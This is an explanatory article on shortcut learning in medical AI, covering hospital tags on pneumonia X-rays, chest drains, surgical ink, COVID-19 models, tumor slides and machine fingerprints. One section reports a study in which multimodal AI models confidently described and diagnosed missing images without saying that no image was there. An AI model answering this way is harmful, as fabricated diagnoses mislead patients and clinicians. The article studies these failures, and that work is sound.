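# Shortcut learning in safety-critical, cybersecurity and financial AI: documented cases and their costs

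## What is a shortcut, and why does a model that uses one pass its tests?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue unrelated to the task. It scores well on data like the training data but fails when the cue stops matching the answer. Suppose developers want a program (the "model") to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They collect thousands of scans labeled with diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its output matches those diagnoses as closely as possible. If most of the sick patients came from one hospital, and that hospital puts a small tag in the corner of its scans, the model can score well by detecting the tag. It will keep scoring well as long as the tag and the disease appear together. The developers may not discover the problem until a different hospital has installed the model.

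Researchers have described this kind of failure in medicine, driving, computer security and finance, and animals show it too. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small involuntary movements by the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

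Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the first general account of shortcut learning in machines in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of deep neural networks (the many-layered models behind most current AI) share this cause. Their simplest demonstration is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters move the shapes around, it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes were. At least three rules would have solved the original task: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The training pictures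 contain nothing to indicate which rule the experimenters intended.

An internal test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. External validation uses data from a place, device, population or period that the training data did not cover. A model that has overfitted, meaning it has only memorised its training examples, fails the internal test. A model that uses a shortcut passes the internal test but fails on data where the cue no longer lines up with the answer. Developers usually build an internal test by shuffling one collection of data and setting part of it aside. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, so the result is a fair estimate of performance on more of the same data. It also leaves any accidental pattern from the way the data was collected in both parts.

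### A worked example

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 scans from hospital A, 400 of them with pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, 20 of them with pneumonia. A model that ignores the lungs and reads only the hospital's tag could give every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low one.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here, the AUC is an average over every pairing of one of the 420 scans with pneumonia and one of the 1,580 without. A pair counts as 1 if the pneumonia scan scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are tied, and 0 otherwise.

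| Scan with pneumonia | Scan without pneumonia | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400) | B (980) | 392,000 | right order | 392,000 |
| A (400) | A (600) | 240,000 | tie | 120,000 |
| B (20) | B (980) | 19,600 | tie | 9,800 |
| B (20) | A (600) | 12,000 | wrong order | 0 |
| All | All | 663,600 | | 521,800 |

The AUC is 521,800 divided by 663,600, or about 0.79, which is a respectable score even though the model uses no information from the lungs. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

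An internal test will not reveal this. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the scans, about 200 from each hospital, the pneumonia rates in that fifth will again be close to 40% and 2%, and the AUC will be close to 0.79. Collecting twice as many scans from the same two hospitals would not reveal it either. At a third hospital that uses no tag, all scans get the same score and the AUC is 0.50. If A and B swapped pneumonia rates but kept their tags, the AUC would be 0.21, much worse than guessing.

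A model that uses only the hospital is unlikely, and one that also reads the lungs is harder to spot. Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.70 within each hospital but still ranks every scan from A above every scan from B. Pairs from the same hospital, which were tied before, now count for 0.70 on average instead of 0.50, and the pooled AUC is 0.86. Someone who sees only the pooled figure will think the model is far better at finding pneumonia than it is. Real data can be just as unbalanced. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reached an AUC of 0.861 on X-rays from two hospital systems by sorting them by hospital alone.

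A developer can detect the problem by measuring accuracy separately for the right subgroups. Suppose the tag-reading model calls every scan from A "pneumonia" and every scan from B "clear". It is right on 1,380 of 2,000 scans, or 69%, but wrong on all 600 patients at A without pneumonia and all 20 at B with it. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, is therefore zero. That subgroup is often the one in which the shortcut cue misleads. To measure this, the developer has to know which subgroups to check. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that training methods built around the worst group make the strong assumption that group labels are available during training.

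### Why training favours the cue

Training lowers a model's average error over the examples, whether the model uses the lungs or the hospital tags to do it. In the pneumonia example, we can calculate how much the tags help. Most classifiers train on a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. A model that uses only the overall rate gives every scan a 21% chance of pneumonia, and its average penalty is 0.514. If it instead uses the hospital tag, a few pixels in the corner of the image, it can give scans from hospital A a 40% chance and scans from hospital B a 2% chance, which cuts the penalty by a quarter, to 0.386.

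The tag often has an advantage over the real signs of disease. Ye and colleagues explain that a model that minimises average error will prioritise a cue that is strongly linked to the answer and relatively easy to learn. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that models tend to use the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. Signs of pneumonia are often faint and differ from patient to patient, while a tag looks much the same on every film. Very large models can also memorise the training examples that break the pattern (the 20 sick patients at B), so they never need to learn what those patients have in common with the sick patients at A. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

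Better training can make this problem worse. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part. Because X-rays don't settle every diagnosis, the tag helps even a model that makes perfect use of the lungs, so the model with the best possible score on the pooled data uses the tag.

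D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and describe a second kind. Often the core features would be enough, but many different models reach the same internal score, some by the intended route and some by a shortcut. Training then produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. In experiments on computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records, they changed details as trivial as the random seed (the number that fixes a model's random starting point). The resulting models matched on the internal test but diverged on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. Two runs of the same code on the same data could end up with different shortcuts. Evidence about one trained model therefore does not automatically carry over to the next version, even when the two have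 the same test score.

### Where false cues come from

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and the answer that does not hold reliably outside the data where it was found. Statisticians usually use the term for a link that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The largest group, 126 papers, objected to correlations that fail to generalise, and 104 objected to correlations that are irrelevant to the task. Others objected to cues that a human would not use, or whose use does harm. For someone who has to rely on a model, whether a link will hold matters more than whether it is causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which do not cause each other but predict each other quite well, and will continue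 to, because both follow the phase of the moon. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

False cues reach a model by at least four routes, and people often use the word "shortcut" for all of them. They need separating because no single test or repair will work for all of them.

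**Confounding through data collection.** A confounder is a third factor, such as the hospital where a scan was taken, that influences both the cue and the answer. In the worked example, the hospital determines which tag appears on the film and, through the patients it admits, how common pneumonia is. Many machine-learning papers call the tag itself the confounder, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends against this. Some links between cue and answer exist in the world before anyone collects data, as when water birds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from the data collection, as when only the water-bird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. In both cases, the link becomes a shortcut in the strict sense only when a model relies on it.

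**Data leakage** is the use in training or testing of information that would not be available when a real prediction is made. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reported 294 affected papers across 17 fields and distinguished eight types of leakage. One of their examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included blood-pressure drugs. The drug record is a shortcut in the strict sense because it works well on old patient files but is missing for a new patient who has not yet been diagnosed.

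Other leaks inflate the test score without affecting the rule the model learns. Images of the same patient may appear in both the training and the test data, or a researcher may choose the input variables after looking at the whole dataset. These leaks are not shortcuts, because they need not involve a false cue, and a properly separated internal test would lower the score. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include test samples that do not represent the population of interest, and they put the hospital finding of Zech and colleagues in that category. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing causes, since a hospital tag is still available when the model makes a real prediction but is no longer informative.

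A proxy label is a recorded quantity, such as medical spending, that serves as the training target in place of the one that matters. A model meant to find the sickest patients may learn from spending because the database records spending. It can then predict spending accurately and still rank patients wrongly by need. The training target was wrong from the start, so this is not a shortcut in the strict sense, where a cue stops matching the answer. External validation at a new hospital will not help if that hospital also scores the model against spending. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise treat poor proxies as a data-quality problem, separate from leakage.

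**Chance patterns selected from many trials.** An analyst who tries enough rules on the same records will find some that fit by luck. New data from the same source will normally expose them, so this is a form of overfitting and also falls outside the strict sense of a shortcut. Bell and Wang give the example of a link between the moon's phase and air pollution that a new sample corrects. An intermediate case arises when a small dataset contains a lucky pattern before anyone splits it. Both halves will tend to contain the pattern, so the held-out half will seem to confirm it, and only newly collected data can show whether it is real.

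### What a failure in use can show

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It differs from shortcut learning, which concerns the rule a model has learned, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. A model can rely on a tag for years without harm if the hospitals and their patients stay the same. A shift can also hurt a model that has no shortcut. For example, a model that reads only genuine signs of disease in the lungs, but learned them from severely ill inpatients, will do worse at a walk-in clinic, where the disease is milder and the signs are fainter.

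Researchers classify shifts by what has changed: the mix of inputs (covariate shift), the frequency of each answer (label shift), or the relation between inputs and answer (concept shift). *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) treats concept shift as the difficult case, citing earlier work that found it to be the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of examples. Concept shift occurs when a tag is no longer associated with pneumonia, but also when fraudsters change their methods and a real sign of fraud stops being one. A model that relied on the old sign of fraud had not taken a shortcut, because the sign was relevant to the task before it went out of date.

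So a drop in accuracy has several possible explanations, and finding the right one is itself a research problem. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method for dividing a drop between a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and answer, because the two call for different remedies. It can compare that relation only for kinds of input that occur in both datasets. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) also attributes a drop to particular shifts, but it assumes a diagram of what causes what, and its simulations include a case in which the diagram is wrong. Methods like these describe how the data changed but do not establish that the model relied on a tag.

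Testing a model on new data does not always reveal whether it uses a shortcut, as two evaluations of COVID-19 X-ray models show. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, the AUC on standard images fell from 0.76 on the original test set to 0.67 on a larger and more recent one. The researchers considered when the images were taken, immunisation, age and sex, and disease severity, and concluded that the model may not generalise well. This does not identify the cause of the drop, and a shortcut is only one possibility. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared ten models. All of them performed only marginally worse at a British hospital trust that had contributed no training data, but poorly on data from abroad. Passing one external validation therefore does not rule out a shortcut, because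 a cue common to a whole national health system would still work in any test carried out inside it.

A shortcut is demonstrated if removing, changing or controlling for the cue changed the model's output or accuracy. It is suspected if the failure fits a shortcut but nobody has tested the cue. A poor result at a new hospital therefore points only to a suspected shortcut, even if the cause seems obvious. The same is true of a heat map (a picture of which parts of an image weighed most in the output) that highlights the tag, until someone alters the tag and checks the model's output.

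D'Amour and colleagues describe three relevant kinds of test. A stratified evaluation reports results separately for each value of some feature. For example, computing the AUC separately for hospital A and hospital B controls for the tag. A contrastive evaluation edits single inputs, for instance by pasting A's tag onto a scan from B, and checks whether the score changes. Either of these can demonstrate a shortcut. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ in some specified way. It can demonstrate a shortcut only if the cue is the only thing that differs, and two real hospitals differ in many ways.

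The most convincing experiments put the cue in conflict with the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a 2026 robotics paper, trains robots on data that pairs each spoken or written instruction with its own irrelevant visual cue, then swaps the cues. If a robot then attempts the task that was paired with the cue instead of the one in the instruction, general clumsiness in a new setting is a poor explanation. The paper reports the rate of these errors separately, whereas an ordinary error rate would combine them with other failures.

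Tests that demonstrate a shortcut have limits. Blacking out a tag also adds a black square to the image, and a model may react to the square because its training images had none. The evidence is stronger when the output moves in the direction expected if the model uses the shortcut, with A's tag raising the score and B's tag lowering it. A change in output also doesn't show how much of a failure in the field the cue accounts for, since a model can rely on a tag a little and make far more errors because of milder disease or a different scanner. Many demonstrations use models that researchers built to study the problem, so a commercial product for the same task needs its own test.

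## What have medical image models read instead of disease?

In published studies, medical image models have based diagnoses on the hospital that took the scan, the tube doctors had inserted to treat the disease, surgical ink on the skin and the electronic noise of one particular machine. The evidence is much stronger for some of these cues than for others, and it is unusually strong for pneumonia because the researchers deliberately varied the cue.

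### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The gap came partly from differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which the hospital used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labeling also contributed, because the software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

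A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out films from the same two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Most of this apparent loss arose because the 0.931 overstated how well the model could tell sick from healthy patients within one hospital. The same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Networks trained at a single site did about as well on their home films (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH). In Indiana they scored lower than the pooled model, at 0.756 and 0.725, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, which is too few to rank the three models.

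The difference matters for screening patients. On each test set, the researchers chose the model's threshold to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The model then raised a false alarm on 29% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled internal test and 77% in Indiana. The rate was also 77% on the NIH films alone, even though the model had trained on NIH data.

The researchers trained a separate network only to identify the hospital a film came from, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Blacking it out would have achieved little, because the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the film. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were individually enough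 to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

Models can also find shortcuts within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency-department films correctly in all 6,254 attempts. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its films with the colors inverted. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use these differences to predict the disease. The researchers noticed the inverted colors only when they looked through the images by hand.

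This evidence shows only that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital. The proof that it did comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and 5% had pneumonia. The researchers varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals, then trained a network on each set.

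| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal disease rates, the internal score and the external score from Indiana agreed. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The number of patients, the overall rate and the hospitals stayed the same, so the pattern is hard to explain except by the link between hospital and diagnosis, which makes this a demonstrated shortcut. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the internal rise because, with 39 cases, the margins of error are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set).

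### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often treat by letting the air out through a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a model trained to find pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Most of the positive X-rays in the data showed a drain, and the model did far worse on those without one than its overall result suggested. The patients without a drain are the ones a detector could help, since doctors have already diagnosed and treated the others.

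The researchers tested for this by splitting the films from one collection by whether a drain was visible. External validation at a second hospital might well have missed the problem, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues had made the same point about cues that come from medical care.

The gap between the two groups could also arise because an untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In two collections of chest X-rays, the model's confidence was consistently higher when a drain was present, in men and in women, and in patients with and without a pneumothorax. A larger pneumothorax would not explain the higher scores in patients who had none. The evidence is still weaker than the pneumonia experiment, since patients with drains are sicker in other ways too,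 and comparing groups of patients can't fully separate the drain's effect from the effects of those other differences.

### Surgical ink

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they cut it out, so ink and melanoma can appear together in a collection of photographs. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported how these markings affect a network that separates melanomas from benign moles. According to the summary in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin next to them was marked. Its specificity, the share of benign moles that it correctly cleared, dropped significantly. The comparison between marked and unmarked skin tests the effect of the markings directly, but there are no internal and external scores to compare. Such an error would probably lead to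 an anxious patient and an unnecessary operation.

Researchers have dealt with ink in different ways. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* describes cutting a set of 668 images to 349 by excluding those with hair, surgical ink or several other defects. This removed the ink but also nearly half the images, and it leaves open how a model would handle the excluded kinds of image in a clinic. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept its marked images, on the grounds that its network had to distinguish two stages of melanoma and all the lesions needed surgery anyway. Ink can't help a network separate the two groups if surgeons mark both equally often. The researchers conceded a theoretical risk that doctors might outline the more suspicious-looking lesions more often, which would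 make ink a cue again.

### COVID-19 X-rays

During the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported systems that could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such systems relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. They blamed the way developers had obtained their training data, which they considered nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. If all the positive films came from one hospital and all the negative films from another, a model that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1 on any internal test.

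*Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that the cues included left and right markers, other annotations and the borders of the image. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the researchers found them using methods that estimate which parts of an image influenced the output, and generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of an image. These findings are better evidence of shortcut learning than the failure in new hospitals, which a different mix of patients could also have caused.

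DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing on external data is not enough to show that a model relies on real signs of disease. This applies to every external test score in this section, including the reassuring ones.

### Mutations on tumor slides

A person could recognise all the cues described so far as irrelevant, but those in cancer pathology are harder to dismiss. Pathologists diagnose tumors by staining thin slices of tissue and viewing them under a microscope. They normally need a separate molecular test to learn which mutations a tumor carries. Over the past several years, researchers have trained networks to predict mutations directly from the stained slide, hoping to make this faster and cheaper.

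In March 2026, Nature Biomedical Engineering published a study of such networks led by Muhammad Dawood, which the University of Warwick summarises in *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. The researchers compared leading machine-learning methods using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The methods were often highly accurate, but much of that accuracy came from features that merely tend to accompany the mutation.

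The main example is BRAF, a gene whose mutations are associated with cancer. BRAF mutations often occur in tumors that also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which cells fail to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. MSI is accompanied by visible changes in the tissue, such as immune cells that have moved into the tumor. A network trained on slides labeled for BRAF mutations can therefore lower its error by learning to recognize MSI, and it may never learn anything specific to BRAF.

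As a hypothetical example, suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumors have MSI, and that 75 of those also have a BRAF mutation. Of the 850 tumors without MSI, 50 have the mutation. A network that detected MSI perfectly but had no other information about BRAF would have an AUC of 0.76 for the mutation. Yet half of the tumors it flagged would not have the mutation, and it would miss 50 of the 125 that did. It would do no better than chance among tumors with MSI or among those without it.

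The researchers therefore tested the models within subgroups, such as only tumors with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers. Every tumor in such a subgroup has the accompanying feature, so the feature can't distinguish tumors with the mutation from those without it. Accuracy fell substantially. This demonstrates a shortcut under the definition used here, because controlling for the cue changed the accuracy. But it doesn't show that the models had learned nothing about the mutations themselves, since a subgroup contains a narrower range of tumors, and similar cases are harder for any model to sort.

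The researchers also compared the networks with tumor grade, which pathologists routinely assign to describe how abnormal a tumor's cells look. For certain tasks, the networks reached accuracy scores of just over 80%, while grade alone reached around 75%. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, likewise reports that models using only the grade sometimes approached the performance of the complex AI systems. For those tasks, a hospital would therefore gain about five points over using the grade already in the patient's file. The comparison doesn't show whether that gain comes from real signs of the mutation or from other features that accompany it.

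Doctors use these biomarkers to choose treatments, and the University of Warwick warns that patients could receive inappropriate therapies if a tool confuses one biomarker with another. The researchers infer this risk from the errors and do not report any harm to patients. They still see a role for the methods in research, in screening candidates for drug development, and in triage or support for a doctor's decision. They do not think current tools should replace molecular testing.

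### Answering questions about missing images

Many newer medical systems are multimodal models, which take text and images and answer in words. Developers usually test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Mirage*, a preprint from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave models benchmark questions with the images removed.

The researchers began with 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, leading systems of late 2025. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that no image was there. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. GPT-5 also scored the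 responses, so the exact rates depend on how it classified them.

The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that said there was one attachment when there was none. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common in total, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. If an image fails to upload in a hospital's software, a system like this could return a diagnosis instead of asking for the image. The models reported that an image was missing more often in the ordinary chat interface than when software called them directly, but mentioning an attachment removed the difference.

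The benchmark results are more relevant to shortcuts. Across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when they had no images. That ratio can be misleading because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would keep about 71% of its accuracy.

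Luck can't explain all of it, however. MicroVQA, on microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, on general medicine, offer five choices per question, so random guessing would score 20%. The first column of results below comes from the paper's counts of correct answers. For the last column, the researchers tested the models with images on only the questions that none of the three had answered correctly without the image.

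| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 52.3% |

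In tests by Asadi and colleagues, two of the three models scored more without images than they gained when images were added, on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini-3-Pro did not. It scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained about 37 points with them, and it scored 38% on MedXpertQA-MM and gained about 40 points. Asadi and colleagues state that image-free accuracy exceeded the gain in every pairing of model and benchmark, but their own counts don't quite support this.

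The last column also looks worse than it should. If three models guessed at random among five choices, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so the cleaning would discard nearly half of a sound benchmark. It actually discarded 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. All three models answered the remaining questions wrongly without the image, and a model that still relies on the text will tend to repeat those wrong answers. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on MicroVQA. The researchers say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

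In their most convincing experiment, they trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have inferred them from the wording of the questions and patterns in the answer choices. For example, a question that asks which lung contains the fluid implies that there is fluid.

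ReXVQA has the same weakness as other internal tests. Its held-out questions came from the same process as its training questions, so their answers could be guessed in the same way. A model can therefore score highly without seeing the X-rays, and comparing its score with a radiologist's gives little evidence of which of them reads X-rays better.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered from text alone by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check seems too lenient, because GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when researchers told it to guess than when they simply left out the image. GPT-5.1 also answered 48% of the four-choice questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without pictures, even though the designers of this general benchmark had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Some of this performance may be due to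 leakage, since the benchmarks are public and the models may have seen the questions in training. Telling Gemini-3-Pro the name of the benchmark raised its score, which is consistent with leakage.

The text-only model must have used a shortcut, because it had only the text. The experiments show that the multimodal models had a shortcut available and that it was enough for a large part of their score. They do not show how much these models use the text when an image is present, and Asadi and colleagues state that they are not claiming models never use images. In the table, images raised every score by at least 16 points.

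Other benchmark designers have tried to make the image harder to ignore. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) pairs each medical image with a correct caption and a copy with one medical term randomly replaced, then tests whether a model can detect the wrong one. This should help, although some random replacements will sound odd even to someone who has not seen the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for each finding separately, because a good average can hide failure on one diagnosis. Its X-ray labels came from written reports, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

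### Fingerprints of individual machines

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) suggests that standardising on one device may not be enough to stop differences in hospital equipment from biasing image models. Photoacoustic imaging is a fairly new technique in which a machine sends laser pulses into the body. The tissue absorbs the light and gives off ultrasound, which the machine uses to map blood and its oxygen content. The study examined four machines of the same commercial model.

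Each machine left its own traces in the images. Laser energy and background sensor noise differed between machines. One machine had ring-shaped noise and broken sensors that caused streaks, and in another every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers corrected for these faults as well as they could in images of patients from two of the machines. On a statistical measure of dependence, the link between the images and the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189. After the correction, the link between the images and the patients' health was only 0.043, so the machine was still much easier to identify from the data than the disease.

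A network could still tell the two machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. It did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.98, from a patch of 3 by 3 millimeters, about 1% of the image. When the researchers also restricted the patch to a single wavelength of light, the AUC dropped to 0.74, still well above guessing.

Then they tested whether a model diagnosing peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, would use the fingerprint. They trained one set of networks on data in which the machine and the diagnosis had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 is no link and 1 is a perfect one. If each machine was used for the same number of patients and half of all the patients were sick, 75% of the patients on one machine would be sick and 25% on the other. They trained a second set on data with no such link.

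The networks trained on correlated data did well as long as the test data had the same link or a stronger one. As the researchers weakened the link and then reversed it, the AUC of these networks fell steadily, while the networks trained on uncorrelated data stayed stable. The networks trained on correlated data tended to classify patients as sick on one machine and healthy on the other. Their specificity differed by 0.50 between the two machines (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.75). For the networks trained on uncorrelated data, the difference was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

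The design resembles that of the pneumonia experiment and is about as persuasive, because the researchers controlled the strength of the cue in both training and testing. However, the study is small, and its patient images came from only two machines. It shows what would happen if machine and diagnosis were linked, not that an existing product has this fault. The images may also contain cues other than the hardware. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) investigated the patient's sex as a shortcut in diagnosing the same disease from photoacoustic images.

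### Which of these models treated patients

Most of the evidence comes from research prototypes. Zech and colleagues only simulated a screening task, and the pneumothorax, tumor-slide and photoacoustic results come from models that researchers trained or assembled for study. DeGrave and colleagues examined systems that other researchers had recently reported. Their work is closer to practice, but it does not document harm in a hospital.

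The multimodal models differ in being sold to the public. Asadi and colleagues cite a figure of over 230 million users who ask health questions every day. However, asking a chatbot about a mole is different from using a model in a radiology department. The experiments also used benchmark questions and invented prompts, so they don't measure how often real users get a diagnosis when the image is missing.

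Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, assessed one of the approved skin cancer products in Australian primary care clinics. Finding out whether ink would mislead that product would require testing it on photographs of the same lesions before and after marking.

### Is a correlated cue always a mistake?

A defender of these models could reply that doctors routinely use correlated cues. A physician on a ward where a third of the patients have pneumonia should suspect it sooner than one at a walk-in clinic. The defender could argue that a model, likewise, should not ignore a cue that carries information about the disease.

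Knowing which hospital took an X-ray does help predict pneumonia across hospitals, but it can't help a radiologist at Mount Sinai decide which of today's films to read first, because every film there comes from the same hospital. That is why the pooled model's AUC of 0.931 fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when measured within each hospital. A hospital that wants its model to account for the local pneumonia rate can enter the rate as a number and update it when it changes.

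A chest drain is even more informative, since doctors insert it because they have found something that needs draining, but by then they have already made the diagnosis. Ink appears a little earlier and records a doctor's suspicion. A network that raises its score because of the ink is repeating that suspicion as though it were a second opinion, which is worse than offering none if the doctor then feels more certain. The noise of a photoacoustic machine is not even indirect evidence of disease, since it contains no information about the patient's arteries.

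The reply is strongest for tumor slides. The connection between MSI and BRAF is biological, so it should hold up better at another hospital than a metal token does, and a network that detects MSI provides some evidence about BRAF. The value of that evidence depends on how the network's answer is used. If every patient gets the molecular test anyway, and the network only decides who gets it first, an imperfect cue may save time and do little damage. But if a negative answer means no test, the errors always fall on the same group of patients. In the invented example above, a network that had learned only MSI would miss all 50 patients who have a BRAF mutation without MSI.

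## What goes wrong when patient records show treatment and spending rather than illness?

A chest drain on an X-ray reflects a doctor's decision, and hospital records are full of similar evidence. Along with measurements of the patient's body, such as temperature, they contain blood-test orders, antibiotic doses and bills, which show what other people did about the patient's condition. Even a missing test result can be informative, because doctors tend not to order tests for someone who looks well. A model trained on these records learns about the illness and the response to it together.

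A model trained on records of treatment and spending can go wrong in two ways. Its inputs can include doctors' orders, as they did in a widely used tool for detecting sepsis. Treatment and spending can also shape the outcome it learns to predict, and then even a perfect prediction may be a poor guide to who needs care.

### The asthma rule

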